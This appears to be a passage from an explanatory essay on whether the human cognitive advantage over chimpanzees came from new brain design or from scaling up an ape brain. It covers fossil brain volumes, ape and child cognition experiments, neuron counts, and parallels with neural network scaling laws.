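# Human brain evolution and neural network scaling: do large gains in ability come from new design or from more of the same?

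## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six million years ago, and the two species' DNA and bodies remain very similar. The human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee brain, but the species differ much more in what they achieve than in brain size. Chimpanzees use tools in the wild and train their young to use them, while humans build cities and spacecraft and pass on what they know in languages with tens of thousands of words.

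Biologists want to know which changes produced this gap. The question also interests researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who want to know whether the rapid gains in neural networks' abilities came from better designs or from larger versions of existing ones. Some writers also use the human case to make forecasts about AI. Both fields are trying to explain a capability jump, which is a gain in ability that is large relative to the change that produced it, or to the time it took.

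There are two main readings of the human case. On the new-design reading, a small change in how the brain works made general intelligence possible. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) defend a version centred on language. They propose a single mental operation, "merge", which joins two items into a unit and can then join that unit to something else. For example, merge joins "the" to "apples", then joins "ate" to "the apples". In their account, merge emerged in one rapid event and added to much older abilities.

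On the growth reading, the ape brain kept its design but grew larger and crossed thresholds at which new abilities appeared. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), attribute human abilities to an increase in the amount of information the brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They use a computer model of a pattern learner to show how more capacity could produce a new kind of ability. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so the learner can only memorise. Once its memory holds more than four or five items, shorter rules exist and the learner can find them. The model makes thresholds plausible, but whether chimpanzees sit just below one is an empirical question.

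Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reviews anatomical comparisons between humans and other animals and finds few features that only humans have. Other primates have counterparts of the brain areas that support human language, and several types of brain cell once thought to be unique to humans were later found in other mammals. Lancaster concludes that it is still unclear how much of human intelligence comes from new parts and how much from changes in the quantity of shared ones.

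### The split and the growth of the brain

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Other estimates differ, and the review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists figures of 5–7, 7–8 and 10.6 million years. Much of the spread comes from the method. Mutations build up on both lines after they part, so in its simplest form the calculation is:

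time = share of DNA letters that differ ÷ (2 × mutation rate per letter per year)

Halving the assumed mutation rate doubles the estimated date. *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock* notes that the rate measured by comparing parents with their children puts the human–chimpanzee split at 12 million years ago. The same rate puts the human–orangutan split at 31 million years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the fossils. The simple formula also overestimates the date because the ancestral population already contained genetic variation, so some of the differences are older than the split. About six million years is a sensible working figure for the human–chimpanzee split, with an uncertainty of at least a million years.

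Species on the human side of the split are called hominins. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles braincase volumes for most known hominin species. For comparison, living chimpanzees average 405 ml.

| Species or group | When it lived | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
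| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million years ago | 300–350 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| Dmanisi fossils (Caucasus) | 1.9 million years ago | 640 ml | 5 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | after about 2 million years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 512 ml | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 years ago | 426 ml | 1 |
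| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

The oldest entry, *Sahelanthropus*, is hard to reconcile with the date from Yoo and colleagues. If *Sahelanthropus* was a hominin, the split happened at least seven million years ago, but its place in the family tree is uncertain.

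Hominin brains stayed close to ape size for the first several million years, and most of the growth came in the last two million. Researchers disagree about the course of that growth, though neither of the accounts described here has the brain tripling in one step. Tattersall and colleagues describe it as episodic and irregular, and find that brains enlarged independently in at least three lines of *Homo*. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 285 skulls, allowing for body size and for uncertainty in dates and family trees. Püschel's group found that brains grew gradually within species, faster in later species, and found no sign that the appearance of new species drove the growth. Their analysis is the more systematic test, but it depends on sorting fossils into the right species, which Tattersall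 and colleagues think the field does badly. Püschel's group did repeat the analysis under alternative classifications.

Brain volume is also a poor guide to ability in some cases. According to Tattersall and colleagues, hominins with brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, and brain size did not increase when toolmaking began. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points out that *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. The average human brain has shrunk by about 11% since the Pleistocene, while technology has advanced enormously. Tattersall takes the shrinkage as a sign that modern thinking departed from the trend towards bigger brains. Skulls alone are not enough to establish that, because they preserve no record of how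 densely neurons were packed or how they connected.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called an axon. The contact point between two neurons is a synapse. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and much of learning consists of these changes.

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. It has six layers of cells, and similar small circuits repeat across its surface. Different areas handle vision, movement and other tasks. Lancaster reports that humans and other apes have the same layering, and that the human cortex seems to have gained more of the repeating circuits. This fits the "more of the same" explanation, at least at this level of structure.

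Neurons do not normally divide. They come from progenitor cells, which divide in the fetal brain to make either more progenitors or neurons. The main progenitors of the cortex are called radial glia. Because early progenitors double in number with each round of division, small changes in timing can have large effects. If every progenitor goes through one extra round before it starts to make neurons, and nothing else changes, the brain ends up with twice as many neurons. About 1.6 extra rounds would triple the number.

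A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy to make a working molecule, usually a protein. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, and a neuron differs from a liver cell because different genes are active in it. A regulatory element is a stretch of DNA that controls when, where and how strongly a gene is active, but does not itself code for a protein. Evolution can therefore change a brain by changing regulatory elements, without altering any protein.

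A finding from October 2026 shows how gene activity can differ between the species. Cockerill (2026), in *Tiny Genetic Tweak From An Ancient Virus Might've Prevented Chimpanzees From Developing*, describes work led by Patricia Gerdes at Lund University. About four million years ago, a virus left a piece of its DNA in the chimpanzee line, and that piece now helps to silence a gene called *LINC00662*. Humans have the gene without the insertion. Gerdes's team switched the gene off in human organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and the neurons matured less and grew fewer extensions. When the team removed the insertion from chimpanzee stem cells, the gene became active again. Gerdes cautions that removing it would not necessarily transform a chimpanzee's brain, because many genetic and developmental influences separate the two species. Chimpanzees are cousins of humans,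 not ancestors, and some of the differences between the species, including this insertion, arose in the chimpanzee line.

### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds the results and passes on a signal. The parameters correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses, though a real synapse is far more complicated.

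Training sets the parameters. A program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then repeats this with more examples. This error is called the loss. For a language model, which learns to predict the next word or piece of a word, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of two bits, and a probability of one half gives one bit.

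Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples the network processes. Architecture is the fixed plan of a learning system, which includes the kinds of units it has and how they connect, but not its size or what it has learned. Two networks can have the same architecture even if one has a thousand times as many parameters.

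A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, data or training compute. A common form is:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by about 11%, so a thousandfold increase still leaves 71% of it. The formula predicts only loss, so inferring any particular ability from a lower loss requires a separate argument.

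### Three meanings of "small change"

Writers who call the step from ape to human small can mean at least three things: that few DNA differences produced it, that someone who understood the change could describe it in a sentence or a few lines of code, or that one measurable quantity, such as the length of childhood, changed modestly.

A description as brief as "shorter" or "taller" can cover one genetic change or thousands. *The Effects of FGF4 Retrogenes on Canine Morphology* (Bannasch, Batcher and colleagues, 2022) studied two breeds of hunting dog in which some animals carry an extra copy of a growth gene. In one breed, a single inserted copy had a large effect, lowering estimated shoulder height by 16%, from 46.2 to 38.8 cm. This estimate comes from 19 dogs without the insertion and 15 with one copy. Ordinary differences in human height involve many more genetic changes. *A saturated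 map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo and colleagues, 2022) used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 separate DNA variants linked to height. Together they account for about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry, and for less in other groups.

The same confusion affects the debate about merge. Some linguists have inferred from the operation's very short description that a single mutation produced it, since an animal could hardly have half of it. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reject the inference because a simple account of what a brain computes does not imply a simple circuit or a simple genetic cause. The same reasoning would imply that walking on two legs needed only a single mutation. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant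 Theory of Human Language*, modelled how mutations spread through a population and found several mutations with smaller benefits far more likely than one with an enormous benefit. Boeckx worked on both papers, so they are not independent, but the logical argument does not depend on the model. It removes one reason to believe in a sudden origin and leaves open whether merge exists.

The three meanings matter for different purposes. The number of DNA changes bears on how easily evolution could have found the step. It is a poor guide to how easily engineers could copy it, because a mutation works through existing machinery. The dogs' insertion, for example, shortens legs only because dogs have an elaborate system for growing them. An engineer would need the short description. Anyone who expects more of the same to produce new abilities needs to know how much a quantity has to change. A threefold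 larger brain takes few words to describe but is a large change in quantity.

### Four possible sources of a gain

A learning system can improve because its architecture changes, it gets bigger, it learns for longer, or it has better material to learn from. In a brain, architecture covers the kinds of neurons and the plan of their connections. Size is the number of neurons and synapses in a brain, or the number of parameters in a neural network.

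Chet Sherwood, an anthropologist at George Washington University, writes in Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* (2018) that humans pass through childhood more slowly than other apes, and that much of the brain's growth happens after birth, in a rich social setting. The nearest equivalent to this learning time in a neural network is the number of training steps.

Data is what the learner is exposed to, which for a language model is mostly text. A child's data also includes what earlier generations worked out and passed on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives this accumulated knowledge the most weight, and Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) sets out the argument that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. If Henrich is right, comparing individual brains will miss much of the explanation.

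In practice the sources are hard to separate. A longer childhood provides both more time and more data, and a larger brain may be a net benefit only if there is a lot to learn. Engineers can vary one of the four sources while holding the other three fixed, but nobody can do this with human evolution. The following sections cover each source in turn, first for brains and then for AI, beginning with what humans and chimpanzees can do.

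## How human and chimpanzee cognition differ

Adult humans have had years of language and schooling, so psychologists who want to know what the brain itself contributes usually compare apes with young children. If children outperform apes by a similar amount on every kind of task, that supports the view that human abilities came from scaling up an ape-like brain, while a gap limited to one kind of task makes a specific new ability more likely.

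### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes, some of them adults, lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social and included following someone's gaze, copying a solution and working out what a person was trying to do.

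| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills for learning from the people around them. They argue that greater general intelligence would also have raised the children's scores on the tests of physical reasoning.

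The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. About two thirds of the children's lead on the social tasks comes from learning from a demonstration, which was tested in three trials. The two species tied on cause and effect overall, but children did better on three of the four tasks, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Chimpanzees made up the difference on the fourth, a single trial in which 74% of them used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23% of the children. Without that task, the children lead by 80% to 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human skill may therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

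Chimpanzees can learn something by watching, despite their low score for learning from a demonstration. In *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, a person demonstrated one of two ways to use a tool. Children copied the way they had seen. Chimpanzees behaved the same after either demonstration, but did better than chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration. They seem to have learned what the tool could achieve and ignored how the demonstrator moved it.

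### How fast each species learns a rule

In an oddity task, an animal sees three objects, two of them alike, and finds food under the odd one. New objects replace the old ones, so the animal has to learn the rule to keep finding the food. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons still performed at chance after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96.

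The elevenfold difference between young children and chimpanzees is uncertain, because the animal experiment tested only three chimpanzees and three monkeys, and the two groups' results overlapped. Results also depend heavily on procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe another oddity experiment in which apes needed only 530 to 640 trials. In *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity*, Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996) gave children a non-verbal version designed for monkeys. Children up to about six did worse than older children, who performed as well as adults. The children who struggled mastered the task quickly once an experimenter explained the rule in words, so some of the human advantage on such tests may come from instruction.

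Chimpanzees learn general rules. In reversal learning, one of two objects hides food until the experimenter switches the reward to the other. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe apes as learning a strategy that carries over to new pairs of objects, roughly "if a choice stops being rewarded, switch". On this task, apes resemble humans in learning a rule, while lemurs and their relatives tend to learn each reversal from scratch, as a new set of associations.

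### Memory for order and memory for places

Animals find it much harder to remember the order of events than the events themselves. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) pooled 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one experiment, pigeons earned food for responding to one coloured light followed by another (AB), but not to BA, AA or BB. They reached 85% accuracy after 1,000 trials per sequence, whereas humans passed 95% within 25.

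Ghirlanda and colleagues explain the animals' errors with a memory that stores no order at all, only a fading trace of each stimulus. The strength of a trace, *m*, lies between 0 and 1 and changes as follows:

while the stimulus is present: rate of change = r_up × (1 − *m*)

while it is absent: rate of change = −r_down × *m*

Suppose a light's trace covers three quarters of the remaining distance to 1 while that light is on, and halves while the other light is on. After AB, the trace of A is 0.38 and the trace of B is 0.75. After BB they are 0 and 0.94, and after AA they are 0.94 and 0. The memory of AB is therefore much closer to that of BB than to that of AA, and animals do find AB and BB the hardest pair to tell apart. With fitted rates, the model predicted performance in 68 data sets with an average error of 5.9%.

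The animal species did not differ significantly in how fast they learned, despite large differences in brain size. Ghirlanda and colleagues infer that humans encode order differently, which would be a change of design. Their data included no great apes, but *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* later found that bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, also failed to recognise short sequences with any precision. Five humans averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

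The most direct challenge comes from Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*. They argue that coloured lights in an arbitrary order give an animal no reason to attend to order, so they built a task in which order had a physical effect. An experimenter dropped two items into an opaque tube above a box. If a paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube and kept the reward within reach; otherwise the reward fell through and was lost. Participants could choose the tube or take a smaller, certain reward. In a comparison condition, the same order predicted the reward but did not physically cause it.

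Humans did better when the order had a physical effect, and without it children struggled until the age of 10 or 11. This weakens any comparison of animals with human adults alone. The results for apes are much more limited. No chimpanzee passed within the planned 300 trials, though one passed after 324, and too few completed the comparison condition to show whether the physical effect helped them. Reindl and colleagues acknowledge that the task demanded a lot of self-control and working memory, the short-term store of information in use.

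*Sequences and animal intelligence* distinguishes the sequences an animal perceives from those it performs. The best-known memory experiment on chimpanzees tests a performed sequence. Numerals flash briefly together on a touchscreen, and the chimpanzee then presses the places where they were, in numerical order. Because the numerals appear at the same time, the chimpanzee has to remember their places and apply an order it already knows.

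The experiment became famous as a case of chimpanzees matching or beating people. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, chimpanzees scored within the human range with five numerals, but with six they scored 65% against 80% for humans. The chimpanzees had practised for a year in four 50-trial sessions a week, or about 10,000 trials. Someone new to the task has had no practice, so equal scores do not imply equal memory. The result does show that trained chimpanzees can hold about five places in mind.

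### Theories that name one special ability

Many researchers have tried to trace human uniqueness to one mental ability. The four candidates that have attracted the most attention are recursion, theory of mind, shared attention and relational reasoning.

Recursion is the ability to build a structure and then use it as part of a larger one, as when "it is raining" becomes part of "Mary thinks that it is raining". The merge operation is its simplest version. Those who think merge separates humans from apes can point to what apes do after years of language training. In one project, researchers taught a child and a bonobo, from the age of three months, to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. Over nine months of testing at about age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

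The bonobo understood far more than it produced. It could distinguish a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, which requires attention to word order. It had trouble with requests that named two objects at once, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to limited memory, since the grammar of the request is simple. They also cite an experiment in which people and macaque monkeys learned sequences of symbols and then extended them to new combinations. The people tended to nest one pair inside another, and the macaques did so too after extra training. This suggests that macaques have at least some ability to learn nesting, but it doesn't explain why they need more training than people.

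Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others see, want and believe. In Herrmann's battery, children outscored chimpanzees 85% to 59% at reading intentions, which is good evidence for a difference between the species. The skill may draw on more general abilities, so this result does not show that it depends on a separate mental faculty. In false-belief tests, children must predict what a mistaken person will do, and they usually pass at around age five. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a study of three- to five-year-olds in which the ability to handle several relations at once accounted for 80% of the age-related variation on these tests. This is evidence about how children develop, and the gap between species could have a different cause.

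Supporters of the shared-attention explanation think the key change was in motivation as well as skill. They argue that humans are unusually inclined to attend to things together, form joint goals and teach one another, and that these habits give children access to what their group knows. The copying experiments fit this view well, but the habits need not come from a new social faculty. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis by Kliesch that a difference in the timing of physical development could produce a lasting difference in social attention. Young chimpanzees can explore alone, while human infants are alert but nearly immobile and spend months watching their caregivers.

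The broadest proposed difference is in relational reasoning. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that only humans reason about relations between relations, and that this ability underlies many others, including causal reasoning and theory of mind. The standard test shows a pair of items and asks which of two other pairs matches it. If the choices are AA and BC, the correct match for XX is AA and the correct match for XY is BC. The matching pairs have no items in common, so a participant has to compare the relation within each pair, "same" or "different".

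Most animals find relational match-to-sample tasks extremely hard. *Children’s representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks* (Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues, 2017) found that three- and four-year-olds generally failed too, and that children succeeded reliably only at six. The chimpanzee Sarah passed after researchers had taught her symbols for "same" and "different", while chimpanzees without language training failed.

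Animals do better when each display has 16 items instead of two, but apparently because they respond to how varied the display looks, which psychologists measure as entropy. A display of *N* items that all differ has an entropy of log₂ *N*, and a display of identical items has zero. The two kinds of display therefore differ by 4 when they have 16 items but by only 1 when they have two, which is too small a difference for many animals to notice. Pigeons and baboons that had learned to tell 16 identical items from 16 different ones could still do it with eight, but not with two. An animal that understood "same" would succeed with two as well. Hochmann and colleagues suspect that some of the animals later reported to pass the two-item test used a similar shortcut.

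This is the best evidence for a missing concept, but Sarah's success suggests that apes can acquire it if they are given a symbol for it. Reindl and colleagues also describe an experiment in which four-year-olds passed the relational test after practising a simpler matching game, with no verbal explanation. Those children could already compare relations and needed only a hint that relations mattered.

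### A general rise in capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi think the search for one special ability was a mistake. They argue that a genetic increase in general information capacity is enough to explain all the abilities in dispute. More capacity lets a child learn language, and language then extends that capacity, because a word such as "aunt" packs several relations into one item. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon defends Darwin's view that humans and other primates differ in degree, and adds that "differences in degree lead to differences in the kind".

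They draw three predictions from the theory:

- Other species should have some success in every domain that researchers have called uniquely human.
- Humans should have a measurable advantage in basic learning and memory, even with meaningless material.
- Small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new kinds of behaviour.

There is good evidence that apes have some human abilities in partial form. They follow gaze, use simple tools and learn symbols. But most theories in which human abilities evolved from older ones predict this, so the evidence rules out only the most extreme claims of human uniqueness. The human advantage in basic memory is harder to explain if a single ability sets humans apart. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. When repeating a series of locations, baboons scored reliably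 above chance only with three or four locations, while people managed six. Neither task requires grammar or insight into other minds, although people may use words to help remember the pictures.

The pattern-learning model described earlier supports the third prediction. In this model, a rule is a short program that reproduces a sequence. The sequence "abab" shows why memory matters. Suppose the learner has two operations: "pair", to join two things, and "repeat", to repeat something a given number of times. In a simplified count, each letter, number and operation counts as one unit.

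| What the learner holds | Cost of listing it | Rule | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | none, because nothing repeats | – |
| aba | 3 | none, because the second copy is incomplete | – |
| abab | 4 | repeat(pair(a, b), 2) | 5 |
| ababab | 6 | repeat(pair(a, b), 3) | 5 |
| abababab | 8 | repeat(pair(a, b), 4) | 5 |

A learner that can hold only three letters in memory never has two full copies of "ab" to compare. With four letters the repetition is complete, but the list is still shorter than the rule. With six the rule is shorter, and the difference grows as the sequence gets longer. Unlike a list, the rule also lets the learner continue the sequence to any length, or replace the letters and recognise "cdcd" as the same pattern. A different set of operations would slightly shift the point at which the rule becomes shorter, so this simplified count need not exactly match Cantlon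 and Piantadosi's threshold of four or five items.

The model has weaknesses as an account of chimpanzees. A learner with no rule can continue "abab" forever if it has learned that b follows a and a follows b, which requires remembering only one letter at a time. It lacks the abstract pattern that carries over to "cdcd". The numeral experiment is also a problem for the model, because chimpanzees that can hold five places in mind are already at the threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that the number of items is not all that matters, and that it also matters how long a memory lasts and how easily other mental systems can use it. That is a reasonable answer, but the model includes neither of these factors.

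They also appeal to a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as its input length *n* grows, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could also recognise. Such a machine cannot check, for strings of any length, whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. The theorem shows that memory can set a sharp limit on the kinds of problem a machine can solve. But it concerns how memory grows with the input, and ape and human brains both have a fixed amount, so it does not place the two species on opposite sides of that limit.

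### Objections to the capacity account

If apes do badly because humans designed the tests, low scores are poor evidence of low capacity. Herrmann and colleagues found no link between apes' social scores and their boldness with new people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. Earlier studies with the same social tasks also found no sign that apes did better with another ape than with a human partner. Fear of the experimenter is therefore an unlikely explanation for the low scores, but these findings do not address the objection from Reindl and colleagues that people already know what kind of question they are being asked when they take a test.

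Children also grow up with parents who talk to them constantly, which the apes in Herrmann's study did not, although humans fed and cared for them. The bonobo and child who received matched training are the best available control for this difference. The large gap between them suggests that upbringing does not explain the whole difference in cognition, but they were only one pair.

Apes also fail some tasks that require them to remember almost nothing, which is a harder problem for Cantlon and Piantadosi. Bonobos, for example, confuse sequences of two colours. Chimpanzees may also be unable to represent two future outcomes as alternatives. Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees prepare for two outcomes of which only one can happen, but Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) argue in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities* that simpler explanations fit the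 behaviour, so it remains unclear whether they can. If they cannot, an inability to hold two items in memory is unlikely to be the reason.

The relational test is easier to reconcile with limited capacity. Each display contains only two items, but a participant has to compare one pair with another, and so keep track of four items and two relations. Some support for this explanation comes from adults, who shift from matching by relation to matching by object when they have to hold extra material in memory. Capacity is therefore necessary for this kind of reasoning, though the experiment cannot show that it is sufficient.

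The two-colour sequences are harder to explain this way. Ghirlanda and colleagues take their data as evidence of a different code, while Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the same data as evidence of greater human capacity. The animals showed no clear ranking, which favours a different code, because monkeys should do much better than pigeons if a general capacity grows with the brain. Few of the experiments used primates, however, so the evidence is not decisive.

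The capacity account can also be circular, because low capacity doesn't explain an ape's failure on a task if that failure is the only evidence of low capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that capacity is difficult to measure directly, and their figures vary widely. They write that evolution doubled human information capacity, but also cite an estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. The theory would be easier to test if researchers measured capacity on one set of tasks and used it to predict performance on another. A measure that did not depend on behaviour would be better still, and the obvious candidate is the number of neurons in the cortex.

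## Brain size and neuron numbers

A brain's weight does not show how many neurons it contains, because neurons vary in size and share the space with other cells. For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons. When the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists about this number in 2007, none could cite a study behind it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues that direct counts make the human brain look like an ordinary primate brain that has grown very large.

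### Counting neurons

The older counting method, stereology, samples cells in small windows on thin slices of tissue and scales up to the whole. It works well if the windows are representative, but neurons are much denser in some places than in others. Herculano-Houzel and Lent's method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

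1. Cut the brain into its main parts, divide these into small blocks and weigh them.
2. Grind each block in detergent. This breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei, the compartments that hold DNA, intact. Each cell has one nucleus.
3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, and shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly.
4. Count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope, and multiply the average per millilitre by the total volume. This gives the number of cells.
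5. Add an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. Check at least 500 nuclei and multiply the share that carry NeuN by the number of cells.

For example, if a block yields 50 ml of liquid with 2 million nuclei per millilitre, it contained 100 million cells. If 40% of the nuclei carry NeuN, 40 million of those cells were neurons.

The fractionator agrees well with careful stereology. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports 658 million neurons in the main visual area of a chimpanzee's cortex using the fractionator and an automated version of it, and 695 million using stereology.

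The first fractionator count of whole human brains gave an average of 86 billion neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) puts 16 billion of them in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement. Fewer than 1 billion are elsewhere.

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men, whose totals ranged from 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five older women and found an average of 67 billion (interval 61 to 73 billion). Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference.

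Estimates for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists two large stereological studies with averages of 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. A fractionator study of 43 people found 10.2 billion.

The table combines figures from Pittella and from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The inferred figures come from brain mass and the trend in related species.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Basis |
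|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | counted in four brains |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–10 billion | inferred |
| Orangutan | 422 g | 8–9 billion | inferred |
| Chimpanzee | 390 g | 6–7.4 billion | counted; the highest figure is from one female |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | counted in one animal |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | counted in one animal |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion | counted |
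| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | counted |

For the whole gorilla brain, *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives about 30 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human total.

If the figures of 16.3 and 7.4 billion are right, humans have 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. The other human averages would give a ratio between 1.4 and 2.8. Most of this range is compatible with Cantlon and Piantadosi's suggestion that evolution doubled human information capacity. They also estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of a baboon, which is far above the ratio of neurons (less than six).

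### Primate and rodent scaling rules

Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) summarises how brain mass grows with the number of neurons, *N*, from one species to another:

primates: brain mass ∝ *N*^1.0

rodents: brain mass ∝ *N*^1.5

A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about ten times as heavy, while a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is more than 30 times as heavy. A rat has about 200 million neurons in a brain of about 1.8 g, and the human total of 86 billion is 430 times as many. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh:

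1.8 g × 430^1.5 ≈ 16,000 g

The brain would weigh 16 kg, more than ten times as much as a human brain and more than twice as much as a fin whale's. The result is sensitive to the exponent, and 1.6 would give 29 kg.

The two rules differ because the average rodent neuron, including its branches, gets larger as brains gain neurons, while the average primate neuron grows much less. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas compared 41 species and found that the rodent pattern in the cortex also holds for elephants' relatives, hoofed mammals and insect-eaters. They infer that this pattern was ancestral and that early primates departed from it. The departure changed the brain's basic units, so it arguably counts as a change of architecture. But chimpanzees inherited it too, so it cannot explain why humans differ from them.

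Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give a more exact rule for primates, with mass in grams:

brain mass = e^−21.061 × *N*^1.13

For a human brain of 1,509 g, the average in the four-man study, this rule predicts 81 billion neurons, close to the 86 billion counted. The data behind the rule include the human counts, so the match is not an independent test. The cortex fits less well. A separate formula predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for humans and 8.2 billion for chimpanzees, both higher than the counts in the table. The human cortex shows no sign of having more neurons than expected for an ape-like brain of its size, and it may have fewer.

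A primate brain that keeps growing by the same rules may eventually stop gaining processing capacity. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that capacity would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human volume. Beyond that size, the brain would become less efficient, partly because long-range connections take up a growing share of the space.

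### Do neuron counts predict ability?

Elephants are a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, in which ability depends on the total number of neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has fewer neurons than a chimpanzee's, so elephants are consistent with a version of the theory in which ability depends only on cortical neurons.

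That restriction needs a justification, because the cerebellum does more than control movement. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that it contributes to working memory, decision-making and understanding other people. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but elephants have about 45. As a compromise, Avelino-de-Souza's group attributes the surplus to movement and the senses, perhaps to control of the trunk. This is plausible, but nobody has shown what the extra neurons do.

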